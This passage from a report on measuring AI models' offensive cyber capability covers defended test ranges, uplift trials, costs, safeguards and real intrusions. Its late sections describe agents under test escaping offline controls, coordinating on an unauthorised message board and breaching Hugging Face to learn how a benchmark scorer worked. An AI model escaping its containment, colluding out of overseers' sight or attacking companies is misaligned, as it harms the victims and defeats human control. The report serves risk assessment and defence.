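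The same study tested more defensive arrangements on two simpler networks, in one-hour sessions. With no defence, the attacker captured all six flags on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger one. A single defending agent on one machine helped only a little, as the attacker still captured four flags on the smaller network and between 18 and 21 on the larger one. With a defender on every machine, or one defender that controlled them all, the attacker captured nothing on either network. But on the larger network, the defenders did this by making every server unreachable. The study does not score availability, and a real company could not count such an outage as a success.

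These results mostly reflect hardening, even though the defenders were free to respond during the attack. On the simpler networks, the successful defenders locked the machines down before the attacker captured anything. On the larger networks, the defenders had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and a full description of the network. A real security team would also know its own network, but would rarely get half an hour's notice of an attack. Only the Opus 4.6 session on the two-organisation network clearly shows a defender noticing an intruder and then containing it.

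Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also point out that their attacker was noisy, although they had instructed it to be stealthy. They think the noise probably made the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a quieter attacker.

Few published tests include human responders. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026) tested five people with log-analysis experience on the same task as its automated defenders. They faced an automated attacker on a network with simulated users, and had to distinguish the attack from the users' ordinary activity. Three people faced one attack strategy and two faced another. They had only one monitoring dashboard and a fixed set of responses, whereas a real team could do much more. Five people are also too few to set a human baseline. But the design keeps the attacker the same while changing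 the defender, so defenders can be compared.

### What a defended test could record

A test with working defences can produce more than a success rate. Most of the measures below come from the published experiments.

| Measure | What it shows | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached before detection | Whether any response could have come in time | On the company network, both defenders detected the attacker before it took the domain |
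| Time to first detection | How long the attacker works undisturbed | About 20 minutes to 2 hours on the company network |
| Time from detection to containment | How quickly the defender acts | 16 minutes in one session |
| Alerts raised | How much evidence the attacker leaves | 4,157 before the first detection on the two-organisation network |
| Success after a response | Whether the attacker can recover from a setback | The attacker took the company's domain after a full password reset |
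| Services kept running | What the defence costs its owner | 11 of the 25 teams in the Hack The Box matches that patched a flaw |

Detection and takeover times are most useful when reported together. On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender first noticed the attacker after about two hours, and the attacker took over the domain after about four and a half. A better defender would have had about two and a half hours to stop it. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, and the attacker took over the domain after 1 hour 44 minutes. Reporting only that the attacker won both times would leave out that both defenders had a chance to prevent it.

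Alert counts are harder to interpret. The defender took 32 minutes to identify the attacker despite a burst of 4,157 alerts in half an hour. On a busy network, ordinary users and harmless faults set off many alerts, so a tester also needs to know how many the system raises when nobody is attacking.

Counting alerts is nevertheless easy, because it requires monitoring software but no responders. Ghanem argued that ranges should include realistic defensive tools so that testers can measure whether an agent triggers them. Defenders could also use the records to learn what an agent's activity looks like. However, the agent loses nothing by triggering an alert in these tests, so the count may not show how noisy it would be if an alert could end the attack.

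Repeating an attack after changing one defence is a more direct test. Anthropic describes how Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used AI to imitate known attacks faster. Testers repeat such attacks partly to find out whether a defensive change has worked. They could also separate the effect of a response team from the effect of hardening by running the same attack on identical networks, one with the team and one without.

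### Calls for active defenders

Sperisen and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that relevant tests probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because simpler targets had become too easy for models. AISI had reached a similar view in April, when it said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. On the company network, one AI defender tripled the length of the attack, while another made almost no difference against the same attacker. A score from a defended range therefore reflects both the attacker and the defender, and two models' scores are comparable only if both faced the same defence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that reported results for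 automated defenders also still depend on particular scenarios and on assumptions about what the detectors can observe.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in AI defenders, which should improve along with the attackers and so keep the range difficult. This helps a benchmark that would otherwise become too easy, but it makes uplift harder to estimate. If both sides improve at the same rate, the attacker's score may stay flat while the danger to a company with last year's defences increases. To detect that increase, testers need at least one defender that they never upgrade.

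There is also a good case for keeping passive ranges, because many small companies have no security staff and plenty of larger ones take days to act on an alert. A range without responders is realistic in this respect for attacks on such companies. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. AISI's cloud exercise also supports keeping passive ranges, because a company that relied only on the basic alerting system would have received no warning.

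The weight a passive score deserves depends on how many of the attacker's targets fail to respond in time. In a hypothetical example, an agent succeeds in 90% of attacks on organisations that don't respond in time and 10% of attacks on those that do. Its passive score is 90%, but its overall success rate is 58% if 60% of its targets fail to respond in time, and 26% if only 20% of them do. The real mix will differ between attackers. A criminal who will accept any victim can look for organisations that don't respond, while a spy who wants one defence company's plans has to deal with that company's security team.

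## The attacker's skill, budget and access to an unrestricted model

How much an attacker gains from a model also depends on what they could already do, how much they can spend and whether their version of the model refuses harmful requests. In most automated tests, the agent works alone on the testers' budget, usually with safeguards off. The resulting score is then applied to all attackers, from novices to intelligence services.

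### Why uplift needs a comparison group

To measure uplift, researchers can recruit a group of people, give a random half of them access to the model and set everyone the same challenges. They compare two groups because someone who attacked the same target twice, once with the model and once without, would already know the target the second time. With enough people, the two halves have about the same mix of skill and patience, so a large difference in success is probably due to the model.

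Meta's 2024 trial for CyberSecEval 3 used a simpler design. Its 62 volunteers were all Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each attempted one challenge with ordinary internet access, then a different one of similar difficulty with both internet access and Meta's Llama 3 model. Neither the novices nor the experts showed statistically significant uplift. But everyone used the model second, so practice, tiredness or a difference between the challenges could have hidden the model's effect or made it appear to have one.

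Random assignment avoids that problem, but the estimate is still imprecise if the trial is small. Suppose that 8 of 40 novices succeed without a model and 15 of 40 succeed with one. The estimated uplift is 17.5 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 37 points, so the model may have made no difference.

Trials need many more participants when success is rare. In the invented example at the start of this report, a model raised a novice's chance of success against a defended network from 1% to 3%. Researchers would need roughly 770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Uplift is therefore hardest to measure against well-defended targets, where even a small uplift can add a lot to expected losses.

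### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

There is little controlled evidence on cyber uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only half could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some participants were novices and others had technical skills, including some with a background in cybersecurity, but the trial was about people below expert level. Sperisen and colleagues report that participants had eight hours for the harder challenges.

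The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates for completing a chain were not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped. An 18-point gain would matter if real, and a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm one. The finding is firmer for the harder chains, where completion rates were close to zero in both groups, so AI cannot have raised them by much.

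AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. The basic skills would probably be just as useful in a real attack, but the motivation may be less useful, since a criminal who expects to be paid already has a reason to keep going.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference is statistically significant. Both are also hard to interpret because they count only people who finished, so the groups with and without AI may no longer be comparable, even though participants were assigned at random. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, they probably lowered the AI group's average speed, and the speed-up for an individual novice could be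 larger than 2.2 times.

The volunteers also differed from real attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They had no victim to profit from and no risk of arrest. A real novice could also spend weeks on an attack. The extra time might increase uplift if novices learned to use the model well, or reduce it if those without a model caught up by reading.

The models were badly out of date by the time RAND published the trial in May 2026. The newest dated from August 2025, because recruiting people and running sessions takes months. Participants also used the models as chatbots, so they still had to carry out the steps themselves.

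### The same challenges with an agent

In a follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues removed most of the human work by rerunning the trial's challenges with Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the operators did little except step in when a process hung.

No novices took part in the study, so the claim in its title that agents put offensive cyber "within reach of novices" is an inference from the kind of instructions the agent needed. The study also had no new control group, so its only comparison is with the people in the earlier trial.

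That comparison is still useful. In the trial, hardly anyone below expert level finished the harder challenges in the time available, while in the follow-up an agent finished each of them in under an hour. If every novice could run the agent as well as RAND's researchers did, the uplift on those challenges would be close to 100 points. If only half of them managed to install it, give it sensible instructions and notice when it had hung, the uplift would still be near 50. No plausible flaw in the comparison would account for a gap that large. The evidence is much stronger for these challenges, which have no active defenders, than for attacks on real companies.

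The researchers also saw one model build on progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved it time and money. Real attackers could benefit similarly from a system whose owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. In a test, though, these leftovers can make the second model look faster and cheaper than it would be on a fresh target.

Anthropic's investigation found a similar change in how people misuse its models, with attackers applying AI to later stages of an attack, after the first break-in. These stages used to require technical knowledge, but AI can now carry them out for less skilled people. In RAND's trial, by contrast, AI helped novices most at the beginning. One likely reason for the difference is that a chatbot can explain the first steps, while an agent can also perform the later ones. But Anthropic's cases have no comparison group, so nobody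 knows how many of those attackers would have succeeded without AI.

### Agents compared with professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) examines whether an agent can replace a skilled person in penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Agents and human professionals tested the same live organisational network. ARTEMIS, a scaffold built for the study, compared well with the professionals and cost far less.

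This comparison suggests what an unskilled attacker might gain from AI, but it doesn't measure uplift because it didn't test people using AI. If an agent performs about as well as a professional, someone who could never have hired a professional gains roughly the difference between the professional's ability and their own. A professional who uses the same agent may gain much less.

The network was real, but the conditions were easier than in an ordinary attack because the IT team knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that it would otherwise have blocked. This probably helped the noisier participants most, whether human or AI. The professionals actively worked for at most 10 hours over four days of access, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks, so a longer test might have favoured them. The study had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests, so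 it does not establish whether the professionals or the agents were better.

### Time, turns and repeated attempts

An attacker with more money can let an agent run for longer, which helps some models far more than others. ExploitGym's main runs had a two-hour limit, which cut off 36% of GPT-5.5's tasks and 24% of Mythos Preview's. Wang and colleagues therefore ran Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first 30 minutes and made almost no progress after that. Mythos Preview kept adding successes well beyond two hours, without a clear plateau.

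These longer runs raised the number of tasks solved by at least one model from 190 to 239. Mythos Preview presumably solved most of the additional 49, but the extra time may not fully explain the increase. If the six-hour runs started afresh, they were also second attempts at each task, and some would have succeeded by luck.

A short time limit hides more of a strong model's ability than a weak one's. An evaluator who stopped after 30 minutes would see nearly all of Opus 4.6's ability but would have a very incomplete picture of Mythos Preview's.

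Long cyber ranges show a similar pattern. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. On the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens per run. AISI notes that a model can stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. More tokens might help with the second problem but would do little for the first.

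When an evaluation sets a time limit, its results depend partly on how quickly the provider's computers run the model. In ExploitGym, GLM-5.1 used an average of 118 of its 120 minutes and was called about once every 29 seconds, compared with about once every 11 seconds for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1's four successes may therefore understate what it could do on faster hardware.

A limit on turns, such as ExploitBench's 300, removes that disadvantage but penalises models that work in many small steps. GPT-5.5's successful ExploitGym runs averaged 257 calls, so a limit of 300 might have cut off a fair number of them. A spending limit is closer to the constraint most attackers face, but it makes scores depend on current prices.

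Evaluators also differ in how many attempts they allow. ExploitGym gives each model one attempt per task, while Meta counted a success if any of ten attempts worked. How much extra attempts help depends on whether the model fails by chance or always fails on the same tasks. A model with a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt will solve about 67% of tasks at least once in five attempts, while a model that always solves one task in five and never solves the others will still solve only 20%. Both would score about 20% with one attempt per task, so a single-attempt evaluation cannot distinguish them.

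An attacker can also try several models. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, and all seven models together solved 190. GPT-5.5 solved 29 of the extra 33, and the five weaker models added only the other four.

### What a success costs

Wang and colleagues report the average cost of successful runs and of all runs. These averages make it possible to calculate the total spent on the benchmark per success.

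| Model | Average successful run | Average of all runs | Total spent per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $22.99 | $34.55 | about $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | $12.20 | $25.43 | about $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | about $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8.56 | $9.02 | about $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8.08 | $21.76 | about $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | $3.75 | $6.39 | about $1,435 |

The ranking by the last column is the exact reverse of the ranking by the first. GLM-5.1 has the cheapest successful runs because it solves only a few tasks, probably the easiest ones, but its 894 failures cost about $6.40 each. The last column is closer to what an attacker would pay if they didn't know which flaws were exploitable. An attacker who could pick promising flaws in advance would pay less. So would one who didn't mind which flaw worked, since counting every flag GPT-5.5 captured lowers its figure to about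 $148.

Other published costs cover different things, so they are not directly comparable.

| Test | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's challenges, Claude Code | All the challenges together | Under $20 |
| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | One 100-million-token run, successful or not | About $85 |
| The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 | The same | About $46 |
| The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro | The same | $1.19 |
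| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Median solve | $168 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | Median solve | $429 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 run was cheap, but it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released seven months earlier. AISI compared costs more fairly by using only tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. These open models are therefore much cheaper on tasks they can do reliably. The comparison doesn't cover harder tasks, which a cheap model may fail however many times it is run.

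Both Astra models succeeded in every completed Zero Energy run, so the medians Zorz reports for that test leave out fewer failures than most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on its tests were much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although it assumed the same price per token for both models.

An attacker would fail more often against a better-defended network, so each success would cost more. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in only one attempt in 50 and each failure cost as much as a success, an attacker would spend $8,400 per successful intrusion. That is a small sum for a criminal gang that expects a large ransom. The difference between $168 and $429 would matter mainly to an attacker with thousands of targets.

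All of these figures include the cost of using the model but leave out much of what an attacker would spend, including the hours of work needed to choose a target, set up the scaffold and discard approaches that fail. Supervision alone can be a large part of the total. Paying someone $40 an hour to check on a 15.4-hour run for ten minutes of every hour would add about $100 to GPT-6.2 Astra's $168. The Zero Energy figures also leave out the cost of gaining a connection to the company's internal systems, which the agents had from the start.

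More importantly, the $168 figure omits that most attackers cannot buy access to the Astra models as AISI ran them, with safeguards disabled. AISI says the results do not reflect performance where safeguards are active, such as in public use.

### Safeguards on and off

Testers usually switch safeguards off because a refusal gives no evidence of what the model could do if it complied. Wang and colleagues used programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic disable their filters for approved security researchers. These programmes do not remove refusals learned in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, so their scores slightly understate their ability.

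Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent made any tool calls. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 valid requests and did some preliminary exploration, but made no progress towards an exploit. It therefore solved no tasks, compared with 120 when the filters were off. Software mitigations had a smaller effect, reducing GPT-5.5's successes from 120 to 21.

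An ordinary customer who gave GPT-5.5 these tasks with these prompts would have gained about zero uplift. The result covers only one developer's filters and one kind of task, whose instructions plainly ask for an exploit. RAND's trial gives a less clear picture of safeguards in everyday use. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages, which made them less efficient. The trial measured uplift from models with safeguards, whereas Zero Energy and ExploitGym's main runs measured ability without them. This alone could explain part of the difference between the trial's modest results and the high scores on capability tests.

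Safeguards also differ between customers of the same product. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. A single test with safeguards on therefore represents only one kind of account.

The tests in this section correspond to quite different attackers.

| Test condition | Attacker it resembles most |
|---|---|
| Chatbot with safeguards, non-expert user, a few hours (RAND's trial) | Someone with little experience and an ordinary subscription |
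| Public agent, simple instructions, under $20 (RAND's follow-up) | A novice who can install the software |
| GPT-5.5 with default filters (ExploitGym) | An ordinary customer who asks for an exploit |
| Closed model without safeguards, no human help (Zero Energy) | An insider at the developer, or a state that has stolen the model |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who can pay for the computers to run it |

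The evaluations do not cover an expert working with an unrestricted frontier model. This combination may be the most dangerous, since the expert could correct the agent's mistakes. According to Zorz, AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

### Users of open-weight models

Filters that run on a developer's servers have no effect on a copy of the model that somebody else runs. AISI notes that a developer that has published a model's weights can also no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. A closed model's score without safeguards is therefore also a forecast of what attackers will be able to download once open models catch up with closed ones.

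In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks, and about as well as November's Opus 4.5 on the longer ranges. AISI gave each model five attempts per short task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, so the estimate does not seem to depend on the lower token limit. The seven-month figure is less certain because AISI has only a few ranges.

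Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate for a newer model, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks. The estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the methods differ too much for this to show that the gap has widened.

A model only a few months behind the best closed models can still be much less capable, because those models have been improving so quickly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. CAISI and AISI then assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in tests that included ExploitBench (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top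 US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the gap AISI estimated held, attackers could download an equally capable model between January and April 2027. This projection is rough, because AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and the Astra models have since advanced further.

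Developers of open models can also make them less capable at hacking. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If other leading developers of open models did the same, open models could fall further behind closed ones in cyber capability even while catching up in other areas.

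Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. To run such a model, most people would have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts it, and that company could add its own filters. Attackers therefore generally need some money and technical skill to use the largest open models without a developer's restrictions, at least until smaller models can do the same work.

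## Checks against real software and real attacks

Defenders need to know whether a model that does well in tests also does well against real systems. Researchers in education and psychology say a test has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance, as when students with higher entrance exam marks do better at university. A cyber test would have this in a weak sense if models with higher scores were also more successful against real systems. It would have it in a strong sense if the score also forecast the success rate, so that a model scoring 60% would succeed in about 60% of its attacks on real companies, though no single score could forecast the rate for every target.

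The best check would be to run several models against the same sample of real companies and record every attempt. That requires the companies' permission, so most of the evidence comes from tests on commercial products, trials that owners run on their own systems, and investigations of actual intrusions.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* is a benchmark that uses real phones, routers, databases and online services. Irregular plants no flaws in them and does not tell the agent where to look. Each challenge sets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and fixes the agent's starting position, tools, information and budget. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden value. Irregular also looks for partial progress. For instance, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone and gives the agent access only to the phone's browser. If the app's name appears in the agent's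 reasoning, the agent has probably found an unknown flaw.

Irregular is a commercial evaluator, and it worked with OpenAI on its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The table gives success rates by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

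Irregular has to predict difficulty because nobody knows beforehand whether a product can be broken into. It bases its prediction on factors such as the programming language, how closely others have already examined the code, the agent's starting privileges, the likely number of steps and the strength of the mitigations. For a phone, Irregular starts with the score for comparable software and adjusts it for the agent's route in, the goal and the device's settings. After the runs, it compares its predictions with what the models achieved.

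The predicted difficulty of the challenges did not match the results well. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate was nearly the same in the three lower bands. An Easy challenge may be impossible if the product has no flaw that the agent can reach. A Hard one may contain a simple mistake that everyone else missed. Features that make code hard for people to examine may also hinder a model less. Saying that either model "solves Hard challenges" does not describe its abilities well. The comparison between the models is sounder, because both tried the same challenges and Astra solved two and a half times as many as Sol.

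The zeros in the Elite band do not show a firm limit on either model's ability, because some or all of those challenges may have no solution.

FrontierCyber scores also go out of date as vendors fix flaws and researchers publish new ones. Irregular therefore compares models only when they run at the same time on the same snapshot, a fixed version of the whole benchmark. Irregular tested Astra and Sol on the same snapshot but does not give the dates of the runs. If Sol was tested earlier, Astra may have faced slightly easier challenges. The rule also rules out using FrontierCyber scores from different years to measure long-term progress.

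These results apply almost directly to attacks on a single product. Astra found an unknown flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database and used it to run code on the server. An attacker could do the same to any company running that release if they could connect to its database server. But some challenges use old versions with known flaws, and the published results do not separate these from the rest, so the 38% is not a rate of finding zero-days. In the challenge where Astra took over a browser's JavaScript engine, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it.

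FrontierCyber does not yet test whether anyone would notice the attack. Irregular mentions challenges in which the agent must avoid setting off alerts only as a possible extension. In a separate set of short tasks on evasion, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. Astra, the newer model, is much better than Sol at breaking in but only about as good at evasion, so a company with good monitoring may have less to fear from it than the FrontierCyber scores suggest.

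Other benchmarks use prices instead of predicted difficulty. According to Stanford AI Lab, BountyBench contains 40 flaws from 25 real systems. Each flaw earned its finder between $10 and $30,485, so the benchmark can express an agent's success in dollars. The software's owners set these prices for their own purposes, so the prices are more independent than an evaluator's estimate of difficulty. However, a reward reflects what a report was worth to the owner, and an attacker might gain far more or less from the same flaw.

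### The UK government's trial

Defenders can also try models on their own systems. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search their public code for flaws. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The worst flaws could have let outsiders bypass logins, see private data or run their own code. The organisations have fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

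The case study warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use, and that a high benchmark score does not guarantee success at finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. It concludes that "the model matters less than how it's used". Many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code when they had good surrounding software and well-designed tasks.

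In ExploitBench, by contrast, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 bugs and the public models none in the main runs. The agents there had to turn known flaws into working exploits, while the government's teams were looking for suspicious code. The gap between models may be large for the first task and small for the second. A benchmark that ranks models correctly for an attacker who needs exploits could therefore be a poor guide for a department choosing a model to check its code.

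The trial provides only indirect evidence about attacks. Experts checked the findings, and the aim was to repair flaws rather than break in. One team ran ordinary scanning tools first and gave the results to a model, so not everything the teams found can be attributed to the AI. The UK Government adds that staff already knew about some of the flaws and had other protections against them. The number of flaws therefore overstates how many ways an attacker could get in.

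The agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them. Someone attacking a live system would have a similar problem.

### Three intrusions

Real attackers face whatever defences their victims have, including the monitoring that most tests omit. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign against company firewalls. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* is a security firm's account of a ransomware case. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) as the victim of the July intrusion by agents that OpenAI was testing.

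| | Firewall campaign | Ransomware case | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Wrote tools and attack plans | Carried out most steps after the break-in | Carried out the whole intrusion |
| What people supplied | The goal, and much of the work of running the tools | The goal and the main decisions | Only the original test tasks |
| Weaknesses it met | Weak passwords with no second login check | Passwords and access keys stored in code | Unknown software flaws, and a slow response to early signs |
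| Defences that worked | Patches and closed-off services | Protection against unauthorised changes to important code | Detection by an AI-assisted system, then containment |

### Easy targets and hardened ones

The attacker in the firewall campaign was a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably seeking money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, they got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's investigators did not see the attacker use any flaws in the firewalls. In several organisations, the attacker then took over Active Directory and stole its complete password records.

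The attacker did much worse against better-protected systems. Their notes record that they repeatedly failed because the owners had installed patches or closed the services the attacker wanted to use. They described the most important systems in one victim's network as "well-protected". According to AWS, they usually moved on to easier victims.

These failures show that basic defences worked against this attacker, but a more capable agent might have got past them. The AI produced accurate commands, but the attacker could not repair an exploit that failed or change the plan when a network was not what they expected. An agent working by itself can do some of this. The campaign also ended before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 raised the test scores in April. The attacker might have succeeded with more effort instead of moving on, but someone with thousands of possible victims has little reason to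 spend a week on one.

AI seems to have helped the attacker mainly by increasing the number of victims. AWS judges that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. This is an expert opinion without a comparison group, but it fits the distinction Murray and colleagues draw between uplift in volume and uplift in efficacy. A benchmark that measures success on one hard target would have missed most of this attacker's uplift.

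In the ransomware case, the agents' advantage was speed. The attack did not need a new zero-day. The agents used more than 50 known attack techniques in under 10 hours, work that Unit 42 says would normally take human operators about two weeks. At that speed, an attacker could complete an attack overnight, before a company without night staff had read its alerts.

The agents also tried to plant hidden ways back into the company's systems by changing its code. They were stopped by branch protection, a control that can require another person to approve a change. A faster or more persistent agent does not automatically get around such a rule. Tests rarely include such approval, although many companies use it.

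The attacker said while negotiating the ransom that AI did the work, but may have wanted to frighten the victim. Unit 42 also found supporting traces, such as notes that agents had passed to one another and scripts that were very probably AI-generated. Its two-week figure is an estimate, and Unit 42 sells protection against this kind of attack.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got past the controls meant to keep them offline, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research network and of Hugging Face. No human told them to attack either company.

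Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on ExploitGym tasks that had no solution. The agents appear to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

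The agents reached some internal datasets and obtained credentials for several services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, and it verified that its published software was clean. An article from SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face said no user data was taken. The article's writer co-authored a post-mortem of the incident.

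Hugging Face had monitoring, but each of the agents' first probes fell below the level that would have prompted staff to investigate, according to SANS. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the agents were inside for about three days before Hugging Face detected them, even though they repeated themselves and often failed to hide what they were doing. Agents in AISI's cloud exercise could also be noisy without anyone stopping them.

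Hugging Face eventually caught the intrusion with a system that uses AI to sort security alerts and connect weak signals. The company contained the attack before OpenAI contacted it. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. That change suggests slow response had been a weakness. The company also replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, because responders could not distinguish stray benchmark code from malicious software.

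When responders asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A company without such a model ready would have responded more slowly. The defender environment therefore includes the AI tools that responders can use, and a cyber range would have to supply them to represent a company like this one.

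### How far test capability carried over

The July incident is strong evidence that the abilities these tests measure can work against a live company, not only in artificial environments. The agents found unknown flaws, gained privileges and moved between systems, and they did so against a security team that had not set up the network as a test.

The July incident is much weaker evidence about how well a particular score predicts success. An ExploitGym score measures agents working separately, one task at a time. In July, hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own task because the results would help the others. A forecast based on single-agent scores would probably have underestimated what the group could do.

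Outsiders cannot test the model that did most of the work in the breach. OpenAI describes it as an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol agents played a smaller part, reproducing an exploit and copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Sol later solved nothing on Zero Energy, even though it had contributed to a real breach when other agents had done the harder work. A model that scores zero on a difficult range can therefore still harm a company that someone else has already broken into.

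Not all of the agents' success required great skill. They also used a system on Modal, a cloud platform, to launch attacks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to Modal, a customer had left the system open, which let anyone on the internet run code in it. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. The customer's mistake was an ordinary one, like the router error in Zero Energy.

Hugging Face may also have been easier to attack than other companies of its size, because its business involves processing files that strangers upload. Its disclosure does not list the protections it had before the attack, so its defences are hard to compare with those of Zero Energy or an ordinary company.

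### Which attacks become public

All three reports exist because someone noticed an intrusion, investigated it and chose to publish, so they leave out undetected intrusions and most failed attempts. Amazon's investigators could describe the firewall attacker's failures only because the attacker had left plans and notes on a publicly accessible server. Without those files, the investigators would have had little more than a list of victims.

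This selection can distort the picture of which companies are at risk. Suppose attackers using AI break into 100 companies with poor monitoring and 20 with good monitoring. If the first group notices 10% of intrusions and the second notices 80%, the first will have 10 cases to report and the second will have 16. Most of the known victims would have good monitoring, even though five out of six intrusions were at companies with poor monitoring. The success rate of attacks still couldn't be calculated from these figures, because they leave out failed attempts.

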